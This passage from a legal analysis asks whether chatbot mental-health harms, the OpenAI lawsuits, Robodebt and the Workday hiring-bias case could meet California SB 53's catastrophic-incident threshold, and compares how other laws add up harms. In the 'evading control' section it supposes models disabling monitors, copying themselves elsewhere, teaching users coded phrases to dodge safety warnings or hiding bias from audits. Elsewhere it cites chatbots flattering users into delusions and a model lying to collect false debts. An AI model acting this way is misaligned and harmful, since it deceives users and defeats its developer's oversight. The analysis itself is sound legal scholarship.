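| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users belong to more than one group, so adding the rows would count them more than once. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies the 0.07 percent share to psychosis, mania and suicidal ideation together, but OpenAI's figure covers only psychosis and mania. The share for suicidal planning is about twice as large.

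These shares describe users' condition, and many of these people would be ill or suicidal even if they had never opened ChatGPT. OpenAI also says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases. Because these conditions are so rare, if the system wrongly flagged just one healthy user in 2,000, mistakes would make up about 70 percent of the psychosis and mania group.

The model's responses to such users vary by version. Clinicians compared an updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations. The newer model gave 39 percent fewer undesirable responses about psychosis and similar problems, and 52 percent fewer about suicide.

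Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, studied how the company's chatbot, Claude, behaved in 1.5 million conversations between December 12 and 19, 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest, from none to severe, for their potential to distort the user's view of reality. A severe rating meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. Over 95 percent of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

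The researchers found severe potential in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. In 0.048 percent, they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. They think the true rate is probably higher, because people may never return to tell the chatbot what happened. But these are counts of conversations, not people, and a false belief usually isn't a mental illness. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential, so training models on user approval may make the problem worse.

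Searches of medical records come closer to counting injuries. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 28 patients whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis, 17 of whom were having a first psychotic episode. The search would have missed patients whose clinicians never asked about chatbots. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that a similar search in Denmark found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences.

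*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 accounts from people who reported harm to themselves or someone they knew. Raters found descriptions of delusional beliefs in 102 of the accounts, and four second-hand accounts described a suicide. Everyone in the sample had already linked the harm to a chatbot, so the study can't show how common such harm is.

None of these studies can show what would have happened without the chatbot, but an experiment can provide better evidence. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI that sought a relationship with the user and AI that avoided one. It found no discernible difference in emotional or social health after a month. This is good evidence against a large average effect, but an experiment can easily miss rare, severe harm, as in the suicide example.

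### What the lawsuits allege

Two plaintiffs' legal groups say they filed the first US wrongful-death suit of this kind in October 2024, against the chatbot company Character.AI, its founders and Google. Their account is in a memorandum attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which coordinated twelve later suits against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, notes that five of the eight suits in the original motion allege wrongful death. The people who died were aged 16 to 48.

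The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to create psychological dependency, with features such as a lasting memory of personal details and a tendency to affirm users' emotions. They also say that the company did not test it properly or warn of its risks. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. The company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

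In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In August, the judge in the coordinated cases approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Both rulings are procedural, and neither decides whether ChatGPT caused a death.

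On October 14, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June, and private plaintiffs filed four suits in San Francisco the same day, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. One of the private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, so they may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

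### Would there be enough deaths or serious injuries?

These suits and studies describe far fewer than 51 deaths. But a catastrophic risk can exist before anyone has died, and many users are vulnerable. If ChatGPT contributed to the deaths of one in 20,000 of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, that would be 60 deaths. Research has not yet established whether the real rate is higher or lower.

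The threshold would be easier to reach if psychiatric injuries counted. If one in 10,000 of the 560,000 users with possible psychosis or mania suffered a serious psychiatric injury, there would be 56 victims.

SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury", the term used in its casualty threshold. In the enacted text in AGORA, the reporting triggers for stolen weights and loss of control require "bodily injury", and the 24-hour disclosure rule refers to "serious physical injury". A lawyer for injured users would argue that the legislature wrote "bodily" or "physical" when it wanted to exclude psychiatric harm, and used neither word in the casualty threshold. This is a good argument because all three phrases are in the same chapter. A psychotic episode that puts someone in the hospital is also a serious injury in the ordinary sense of the words.

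The developer could reply that "serious injury" comes right after "death" in a sentence about weapons, murder and assault, where most readers would think of physical wounds. It could add that California lawmakers mention psychological harm when they mean to cover it. For example, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analyzes a bill on children and companion chatbots whose definition of harm lists "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm" separately from physical harm. But that bill came a year after SB 53, so it is weak evidence of what legislators meant in the earlier law. The instruction to read SB 53 liberally also favors the users.

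A court would probably count a diagnosable psychiatric illness that seriously disabled the person, but would be much less likely to count loneliness or emotional reliance on a chatbot. A suicide attempt that left lasting physical damage would qualify on either reading.

Existing illness makes it harder to count the injuries a chatbot caused. In 18 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, the chatbot seemed to amplify symptoms the patient already had, and it seemed to set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Making an illness much worse can also be a serious injury, but the developer would dispute how much of the damage was new.

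### Assisting suicide is not on the list

Even thousands of psychiatric injuries would fall outside the definition unless the model was engaged in listed conduct. Most harmful conversations don't involve weapons, cyberattacks, extortion or theft, so the remaining listed crimes are murder and assault. Assault involves an attempt at physical violence, which a chatbot doesn't make by talking. Murder is an unlawful killing, but a person who dies by suicide carries out the fatal act.

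Section 401(a) of California's Penal Code makes deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide a separate crime. Four of the suits against OpenAI allege that it violated this section, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, and one of those also alleges manslaughter. Neither crime is on SB 53's list.

The legislature probably left out assisted suicide on purpose. In the same year, it passed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that deals directly with suicide. A court would have little reason to stretch "murder" to cover a danger that legislators had addressed in another statute.

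A lawyer could still argue that a death amounted to murder in an unusual case. For example, if a chatbot persuaded a delusional user that a deadly act was safe, the user would not have chosen to die, and a person who deliberately did the same thing as the chatbot might be guilty of murder. The oversight condition would probably be easy to meet, since the victim isn't supervising the model and usually nobody else is reading the conversation. But the argument would cover few deaths, probably too few to reach the threshold.

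Violence against other people is closer to the listed conduct. The committee's analysis of SB 1119 describes the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people and gravely wounded dozens more. Court filings allege that ChatGPT helped plan the attack. A person who knowingly helps plan a killing can be guilty of murder as an accomplice, so a model's help might be conduct that would count as murder if a human did it. But the attacker directs the model, as a swindler does in a closely supervised fraud, and that could count as meaningful human oversight. So a shooting with 51 victims could fall outside the definition, even though it would be a single incident on almost any test.

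### Is a harmful chatbot evading control?

The clause on a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" could most easily cover harm to mental health, because it requires neither a crime nor an absence of oversight. Under OpenAI's published guidelines, its models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress and should respond safely to signs of suicidal thinking. If a model confirms a user's delusion for weeks, the user's lawyer could argue that it has evaded its developer's control in that respect.

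The argument is weak when the model behaves much as it did when its developer deployed it. "Evading" suggests getting around a control, as a model would by disabling a monitor or copying itself to another server. A flattering chatbot is usually doing what its training rewarded. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) explains that training on human feedback produces sycophancy because users often reward responses they find agreeable. Its formal model shows how such a chatbot could lead even a perfectly rational user toward a false belief without evading any control.

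A safeguard may also fail, for instance by working less well in a long conversation, which is a defect in the product. If every defect counted as evasion, the clause would cover ordinary factual errors and make the rest of the list nearly redundant.

The plaintiffs mainly allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependency, which would mean the model behaved as the company intended. Lawyers can argue inconsistent theories in the alternative, but a jury that accepted this one would have little reason to think the model had evaded its developer's control.

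It is no easier to show that a chatbot evaded the user's control. Sharma and colleagues describe people who called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions, but those users gave up control voluntarily. A user would have a better argument if a chatbot kept bringing up a conspiracy after being told to stop, although the user could still close the app.

The clause would fit much better if a model taught a suicidal user coded phrases so that the conversation wouldn't trigger the developer's automated warnings. It also fits another part of the states' suits, which Bernard and Hendrix say raise concerns about agents that commit computer crimes or act deceptively against the user's intentions.

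### The GPT-4o update

The best real candidate for a single incident is OpenAI's April 2025 release of a GPT-4o update that made the model extremely sycophantic, or eager to flatter and agree with users. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the update caused an outcry on social media and that OpenAI withdrew it. Many users said the flattery made the model unusable, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026).

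This resembles the faulty update to household machines discussed earlier. One company made one change and ended the problem by reversing it. If investigators could trace 51 deaths or serious psychiatric injuries to the withdrawn version, a broad cause test might well treat them as one incident.

Most of the evidence concerns GPT-4o in general, not the withdrawn update. OpenAI released the model in May 2024 and retired it in February 2026, and the lawsuits focus on the model as a whole, according to The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026). The committee's analysis of SB 1119 lists three suicides of young ChatGPT users, in April, June and July 2025. The last two came after OpenAI had withdrawn the update, and the first followed several months of conversations with ChatGPT.

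The Vanderbilt records have the same limitation. Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after GPT-4o's release, but the study covered a longer period after the release than before it, and chatbot use was growing. Bergson and colleagues note that the timing coincides with the model's documented sycophancy but say their study design can't establish causation. Harm from a model's general design over 21 months looks more like an ongoing condition than an incident.

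Even if investigators could prove that the April version caused 51 injuries, SB 53's list of conduct would still be an obstacle. Excessive flattery isn't a listed crime, and OpenAI's ability to withdraw the update is good evidence that the model hadn't evaded the company's control. The example is also hypothetical because the update came before SB 53 became law.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 also upset many users at once. Some had become attached to GPT-4o and complained that the new model had forgotten their rapport. If losing access had caused psychiatric injuries, those injuries would have had a clear common cause, but it would have been the company's decision to replace a model, not listed conduct by a model.

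### Companion-chatbot laws need only one victim

SB 243 addresses the same harm regardless of how many people it affects. *SB 300* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to amend SB 243, sets out the existing law's requirements. An operator can't let a companion chatbot engage with users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows are minors to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

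Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that 50 other people were harmed in the same incident or that the chatbot committed a crime. The law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, and according to the committee's analysis, general-purpose models such as ChatGPT can count as companion chatbots.

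A plaintiff suing under SB 243 has to prove that a violation of the law caused the injury. If the operator followed its suicide protocol and the user died anyway, the law might give the family no claim, although they could still bring an ordinary product liability suit.

SB 1119, as amended in June 2026, would go further for children. Operators would have to assess the likelihood of "covered harm", including severe psychological harm, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. Public prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. The maximum penalty would therefore rise with each child affected, with no threshold number of victims. A single negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

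SB 300 would change companies' duty from taking "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit content for minors to preventing it. TechNet and two other business associations opposed the bill, arguing that one failure to block prohibited sexual content could make a company liable regardless of the safeguards it had used.

SB 243 also requires operators to report information from across their users to California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year from July 2027, with no casualty threshold. The reports must not identify users, and the office must publish data from them.

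## Could discrimination or wrongful denial of benefits meet the threshold?

Discrimination is further from SB 53's definition than fraud or harm to mental health. Being denied a job or a loan because of a biased AI tool doesn't usually kill or seriously injure people, and they may not lose any property. Bias also isn't among the types of conduct the definition lists, and years of individual rejections are hard to describe as a single incident.

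According to CalMatters, critics complained soon after the law passed that the definition leaves out AI's potential to perpetuate racism and sexism. They also complained that the law doesn't apply to systems governments use to score people, which can lead to denied services or accusations of fraud.

Two large cases, one about benefits and one about hiring, show how far such harm can spread. Neither is about a frontier model.

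### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system known as Robodebt to find people it thought it had overpaid in social security. According to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over every fortnight in the period, and compared the result with the income the person had reported at the time.

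Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits in the second half. Averaging the earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$500 each, so the person would seem to have failed to report A$500 of income in each fortnight on benefits.

The government eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averaging. By then it had demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

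At roughly 65 US cents to the Australian dollar, the government demanded about US$1.15 billion and collected about US$490 million. Robodebt would therefore exceed SB 53's property threshold only if a false demand counts as a loss. The Australian judge concluded that people who had paid nothing had suffered no economic loss, which suggests that it doesn't. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, gives a larger figure, more than A$2.4 billion, but that is the cost to the government after several class actions.

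A Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to ACS, the illegal debts are known to have contributed to the suicides of two young men, and the commission was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". The known deaths are far below SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. People in the class action also described severe anxiety and suicidal thoughts. With 433,000 people affected, more than 50 may have suffered a serious psychiatric illness, but the known cases don't establish that.

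Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reports the commission's findings that the deaths didn't lead either responsible department to review the whole scheme, although each death may have prompted an internal review of that person's case. This is a common problem with scattered harm, because an organization that investigates every case separately may never notice the total.

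### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. He sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's AI tools discriminate by race, age and disability. One of the tools compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low".

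The plaintiffs also allege that the software screens people out based on signs of illness, such as gaps in employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says the claims are false and that its tools look only at qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. Workday had argued that the group was far too big, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software since September 2020. Judge Rita Lin called this a rough estimate and said that the breadth of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice. The figure counts applications rather than people,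 and it includes applications from people under 40 and applications that Workday's AI never scored.

The case has moved slowly since then. In March 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants can sue under the federal age discrimination law over practices that disproportionately hurt older people, even without intent to discriminate (HR Dive, 2026). In June she let a disability claim and claims under California law proceed, and by early July she had denied Workday permission to appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

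On November 10, Workday asked Lin to reject the plaintiffs' proposed class actions and break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The company argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of them (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

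The 2025 order contains no estimate of lost pay. If each lost job would have paid $50,000 in its first year, the total would reach $1 billion at 20,000 lost jobs, or one for every 55,000 rejected applications. SB 53 has no provision for subtracting other people's gains, just as it has none for subtracting lives saved, even if a developer objects that a biased tool moves jobs from some applicants to others without reducing total pay.

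The applicants' best argument for a single incident is that one system affected all of them. Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged a "unified policy", and wrote that on the main question the applicants' claims "rise and fall together". Insurance cases that counted an employer's pattern of discrimination as one occurrence also support this argument. People who track AI harms also use "incident" loosely. For example, one AI-generated entry in the OECD's public monitor, *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Discrimination in Job Screening* (2026), covers the whole dispute.

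These points probably aren't enough to establish a single incident. Lin was deciding whether applicants could use common evidence, and at that stage they needed little more than plausible allegations. A policy that operates for five years is a standing condition rather than an event. Workday also disputes that there was one policy, saying that two companies built the three features now at issue and that each employer chooses whether to switch them on.

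### Is a lost job or benefit lost property?

Because SB 53 counts intangible property, a lawyer could try to include lost wages, credit or benefits.

The argument for including them is that a bank balance counts as property even though it is only the bank's promise to pay. An employer's debt for work already done is much the same, and so is a government's promise to pay a benefit it has approved. Since 1970, the US Supreme Court has required a hearing before a state cuts off welfare payments, treating them as a kind of property for people who qualify. The exclusion for lost equity value also supports this reading slightly, since legislators would hardly have needed it if "loss of property" covered only stolen or destroyed things.

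The developer could argue that the equity exclusion instead shows that legislators didn't want broad economic losses to trigger the law. It could add that the welfare cases are about when a government owes someone a hearing, and that even they don't protect mere hopes. A job applicant has a weaker claim than a university teacher whose one-year contract has ended, and the Supreme Court held in 1972 that one such teacher had no property interest in being rehired.

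Lin's reasoning in the Workday case also favors the developer. She described the injury as the loss of an equal chance to compete, "not the denial of the job itself". That makes it easier for applicants to seek an order stopping the practice, because they don't have to show that they would have been hired. But it is hard to describe an equal chance as property, and even harder to put a dollar value on it.

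Credit is an intermediate case because someone who is refused a loan doesn't get the money but doesn't owe it either, while a borrower who is overcharged loses cash. Paying two percentage points too much on a $20,000 loan costs a borrower about $400 a year. If a biased model overcharged 2.5 million borrowers by that much, they would lose about a billion dollars in a year.

A court would probably count money that people paid, as in Robodebt or the overpriced loans, toward the threshold. It might well count approved benefits that an agency wrongly stopped. If a state cut off $1,000 a month from 100,000 people for 11 months, they would lose $1.1 billion in total. A court is unlikely to count wages from jobs that applicants never got.

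### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose many employers use a biased hiring tool, and a US state runs its own version of Robodebt on the same scale. Each row of the table changes one fact and keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Change | What still fails for hiring | What still fails for false debts |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model makes every decision without human review | Kind of harm, single incident, listed conduct | Amount lost, single incident, listed conduct |
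| The losses count as property and exceed $1 billion | Single incident, listed conduct | Single incident, listed conduct |
| One faulty update causes all the losses in a weekend | Listed conduct | Listed conduct |
| The model knowingly lies to get the result | Listed conduct | Probably nothing |

The oversight condition matters only for cyberattacks and the listed crimes. Rejecting applicants because of their age is illegal, but it isn't one of those crimes, so removing the human reviewers makes no difference under that condition.

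Deaths wouldn't solve this problem either. If the state's false debts contributed to 51 suicides, the question about property wouldn't matter, but an official who wrongly demands money without intending to kill anyone hasn't committed murder.

The two cases differ in the last row. If a model lies to an employer about an applicant, the applicant may not get the job but doesn't hand over any property. If a model lies that someone owes a debt and collects the money, that looks like theft by false pretense. It might also be extortion, which in California can include using the authority of a public office to take money that isn't owed.

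Robodebt shows how much depends on what officials knew. In 2021, the Australian judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission later found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). A sealed chapter of the commission's report recommended criminal and civil investigations, all of which had ended by the time the chapter became public in 2026, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

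Under SB 53, the question depends on the model's conduct, so even proof that officials lied wouldn't settle it. A clerk who applied the averaging formula in good faith wouldn't be a thief. Unlike a formula, a frontier model could read a person's payslips, recognize that the person owed nothing and demand the money anyway. The false debts could then meet the definition, but they would be mass theft over a weekend, much like the fake security warning in the banking app.

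Applicants could also rely on the clause on evading control. If an employer told a model to ignore age and the model inferred it from graduation dates, most people would call that a defect. If the model also hid this from the employer's bias audit, the applicants could argue that it had evaded its user's control, but they would still need to show a loss of property.

The exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" wouldn't protect the developer in the false-debt example, because a state agency runs the scheme. It might not protect the developer in a federal scheme either if the debts were unlawful. But a developer has to assess risks in advance, when it may not know whether a government program is lawful. The unlawful Robodebt scheme, for example, ran for more than four years.

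### Deleting the single-incident words

Five years of biased rejections would fall outside the definition even if legislators deleted the single-incident requirement and kept the list of conduct. The rejections could then be added up, like the losses from the faulty update, but discrimination isn't on the list and a lost chance at a job probably isn't property. The July 2025 draft's "scheme, or course of conduct" wouldn't have covered them either, since the harm still had to involve a dangerous capability.

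To cover discrimination, legislators would have to add it to the list and also add a new kind of harm, such as lost income or the denial of a legal right. If they counted victims, they would also have to decide how many unfair rejections are as serious as 50 deaths. They may have preferred to leave the subject to existing anti-discrimination laws.

The same deletion would probably be enough for the AI agent's 300-day investment scam to qualify, because theft is already on the list and the victims' money is clearly property.

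## How do other laws add up scattered harms?

If legislators deleted the word "single" from SB 53, they would still have to decide which of a model's harms to add together and over what period. Lawmakers in finance, product safety and consumer protection have solved the same problem in different ways.

### Repeated failures at a bank

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes banks and other financial firms report major computer failures and cyberattacks. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), an incident normally counts as major only if it affects a critical service and passes at least two of six thresholds. One threshold is more than 100,000 affected clients, or more than 10 percent of a service's clients. Another is costs above €100,000.

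Smaller incidents count as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and would together pass the test. Firms must check for such patterns every month, although the smallest are exempt.

Suppose a bank's payment app has a million users and crashes four times in five months because of the same bug. Each crash locks out 30,000 different customers and costs the bank €30,000. Assuming no other threshold applies, the bank doesn't have to report any single crash. Together the crashes affect 120,000 customers and cost €120,000, so the bank has to report all four as one major incident.

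According to the regulation's preamble, recurring incidents with a similar cause can point to serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk. The rule is therefore meant to reveal those weaknesses as much as to count the total damage. A separate EU rule for digital infrastructure has the same six-month window and root-cause test but adds up only financial losses, according to Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024).

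Under a rule like DORA's, the 80 injuries from the faulty update to household machines would clearly count together, because one fault caused them all within three months. The rule's time window also limits how many harms a broad cause test can add together. For the product that seriously injured one user a month, the total would never go much above six on the natural reading of that window.

DORA also settles some questions that SB 53 leaves open. Firms count their losses "without accounting for financial recoveries", so money that the police later freeze and return would not reduce the total. A firm that doesn't know when an incident began measures its duration from when it was detected, or from the first trace in its logs. If it can't count the affected customers, it estimates the number from comparable periods.

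Banks can readily follow such a rule because the failures happen in their own systems, but an AI developer may never learn that a user has died.

### Three lawsuits in two years

Section 37 of the US *Consumer Product Safety Act*, as compiled by the Consumer Product Safety Commission, counts lawsuits instead of injuries. A manufacturer must report to the agency when three lawsuits over death or "grievous bodily injury" from one product model end in a settlement or a win for the plaintiff within the same two-year period. It must report within 30 days of the third result and also report any later ones in that period.

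The two-year periods are fixed. The first began on January 1, 1991, so the current one ends on December 31, 2026. A company that settles three suits in December 2026 has to report them, but if the third settlement comes in January, the count starts again.

The title of FindLaw's *Ending Secrecy in Defective Product Litigation* suggests why Congress wanted Section 37. A company that settles each case separately may be the only one that knows how many there have been. Under Section 37, the regulator learns the count, but the company doesn't have to disclose what it paid. The company can also deny that its product hurt anyone, and the report is not an admission of a defect.

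This avoids much of the difficulty with causation, since the regulator doesn't have to prove that the product caused any of the three deaths. But a settlement is weak evidence, because companies sometimes settle bad claims to save on legal fees. The rule is also slow, because lawsuits can take years to finish and the product may stay on sale in the meantime.

Congress wrote the act with physical goods in mind, and it is doubtful whether a chatbot is a "consumer product". Even if it is, the act treats a product as a separate model when its design, warnings or other features differ in a way that could affect safety. A developer that adjusts its chatbot every few weeks could argue that lawsuits over each version must be counted separately. GPT-4o behaved differently before, during and after its sycophantic April 2025 update, so three successful lawsuits over those versions might not count as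 three lawsuits over one model.

### Small losses for many people

The FTC uses a much looser rule to decide whether a business practice is unfair. Under its 1980 policy statement, the practice must cause substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided, and the injury must not be outweighed by the practice's benefits. A small harm to many people can count as substantial. If a company wrongly charges two million customers $3 each, few will think it worth complaining, but the company has taken $6 million.

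The injuries are counted together because they result from the same practice, with no time window or minimum number of victims. The AI agent's 300-day investment scam would easily count as one practice.

The FTC's approach is less useful for harms that don't cost people money, because the policy statement describes most substantial injuries as monetary. Under the FTC's test, a company can also defend a practice by pointing to its benefits, which don't count under SB 53. The test determines whether a practice is illegal, so it doesn't set a point at which a company should report a growing total of harm.

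### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU AI Act's counterpart to catastrophic risk is "systemic risk". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) divides the definition into three elements. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for instance through apps that other companies build on a model.

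The definition has no casualty threshold and doesn't mention incidents. A model's reach can make a risk significant, so a small harm to each of millions of users falls within it much more easily than under SB 53.

The main obstacle is the word "specific". Hacker and colleagues consider several readings and conclude that the risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in older ones. If older chatbots feed delusions just as often as new ones, that harm would not be a systemic risk, however many people it affected. An agent that can run an investment scam by itself is more likely to qualify, since weaker models couldn't do it. Hacker and colleagues think this restriction is a mistake because less advanced models can also do widespread damage. They also want regulators to consider collective harms, such as the breakdown of an institution, which can exceed the sum of the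 injuries to individuals.

Developers can show that they comply with the act by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Those that sign the safety chapter must always assess four systemic risks: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others and consider examples that include risks to public mental health, non-discrimination and economic security, according to the copy of the code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

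Scattered harms can be covered this way, but a developer might consider a risk to mental health and decide that it isn't systemic. Hacker and colleagues doubt that companies will give much attention to discrimination when it isn't one of the four risks they must always assess.

Once a developer identifies a systemic risk, it must estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable under criteria it wrote and justified in advance.

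### Serious incidents in the EU

The AI Act's reporting rules can apply when an incident seriously harms just one person. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes the definition of a "serious incident", which covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a person's death or serious harm to their health. The definition also covers serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

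Under the code, a developer must report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within 15 days. It must report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model was a cause. A developer that had good reason to link its chatbot to the 200 deaths in 200 homes would therefore have to report every one, whether or not they counted as a single incident.

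The code still encourages developers to notice connections between incidents. A developer's first report must describe the affected group and give start and end dates, or the best available estimates, which suits a long-running harm better than California's single "date of the critical safety incident". The final report must add any related patterns in the developer's monitoring data. The developer may cover several similar incidents in one report if they happen close together, but this doesn't change which incidents it has to report.

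Discrimination is different because the number of people affected helps decide whether a breach is reportable. The European Commission's draft guidance on "high-risk" AI systems, which does not cover general-purpose models, would require reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale". One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The draft gives no number, so a company would have to judge when biased rejections were numerous enough to report.

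Under a related rule, an operator commits a "widespread infringement" if it harms people's collective interests through the same unlawful practice in at least three EU countries at once. If the infringement is also a serious incident, the deadline for reporting it falls from 15 days to two.

### A model bill with a 12-month window

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has proposed a law that would add up harms over a year. The proposal's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, serious injury to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or at least $1 billion in property damage. These thresholds apply "per event or over any 12-month period". A frontier developer whose model caused that much harm would be strictly liable, so victims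 wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless or the model was defective.

The word "any" makes this a rolling window, unlike the fixed periods in the Consumer Product Safety Act. If a model caused 60 deaths from July to December and another 60 from January to June of the next year, the total would be 120. If the law counted each calendar year separately, each year's total would be only 60.

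The summary doesn't require a common root cause or limit the harm to listed conduct. The 200 deaths in a year would qualify if the model caused them, and so would the agent's $1.5 billion scam. The scams by 3,000 unconnected criminals might also qualify if a court found that the model had caused the losses. But the 80 injuries from the faulty update would fall far short of 500.

The table keeps SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion and changes only how the harms are counted. It leaves out the list of conduct and assumes that each harm begins on July 1 and that the deaths and the scam's losses come at a steady rate.

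| Which harms count together | 80 injuries from one update | 200 deaths in a year, 60 of them from one fault | $1.5 billion scam over 300 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same root cause, within six months | 80 people | 60 people, if all 60 died within six months | About $920 million |
| Same calendar year | 80 people | About 100 people in each year | $920 million, then $580 million |
| Any 12-month period | 80 people | 200 people | $1.5 billion |

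The injuries and deaths pass SB 53's threshold under every rule, but the scam passes only under the rolling 12-month window. A six-month limit would exclude it even though one agent ran the whole campaign.

With any threshold of this kind, a small difference in harm can change the legal result. A model that caused 99 deaths every year would never trigger the institute's bill. If it caused 100, the developer would apparently become strictly liable for all of them, including the early deaths. Until then, families would have to rely on existing law, which the bill would leave in place. Even under strict liability, they would have to show that the model caused their relative's death, so the bill wouldn't help much when a harm is visible only in statistics.

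The institute doesn't explain in its summary why it chose a year. Its main argument for strict liability is that "a single failure" could do more damage than any victim or insurer could absorb. That argument applies better to a bioweapon than to a hundred unrelated deaths.

### Adding up risks before anyone is hurt

A threshold can also apply to expected harm, the average harm that a forecast predicts. In the cyberattack forecasts described earlier, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then add up the extra harm from AI across every type of attack. If an attack has several stages, its chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each stage.

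The same method works for fraud, and it doesn't require deciding whether any of the scams are connected. Suppose criminals attempt 30 million scams a year, and a scam succeeds only if the target replies, believes the story and pays. If the chances of getting through these stages are 50, 40 and 50 percent, one scam in ten succeeds. If each successful scam takes $500, victims lose $1.5 billion a year. Now suppose AI raises the chances to 60, 50 and 60 percent. The success rate rises to 18 percent and the losses to $2.7 billion, so AI adds $1.2 billion of harm a year.

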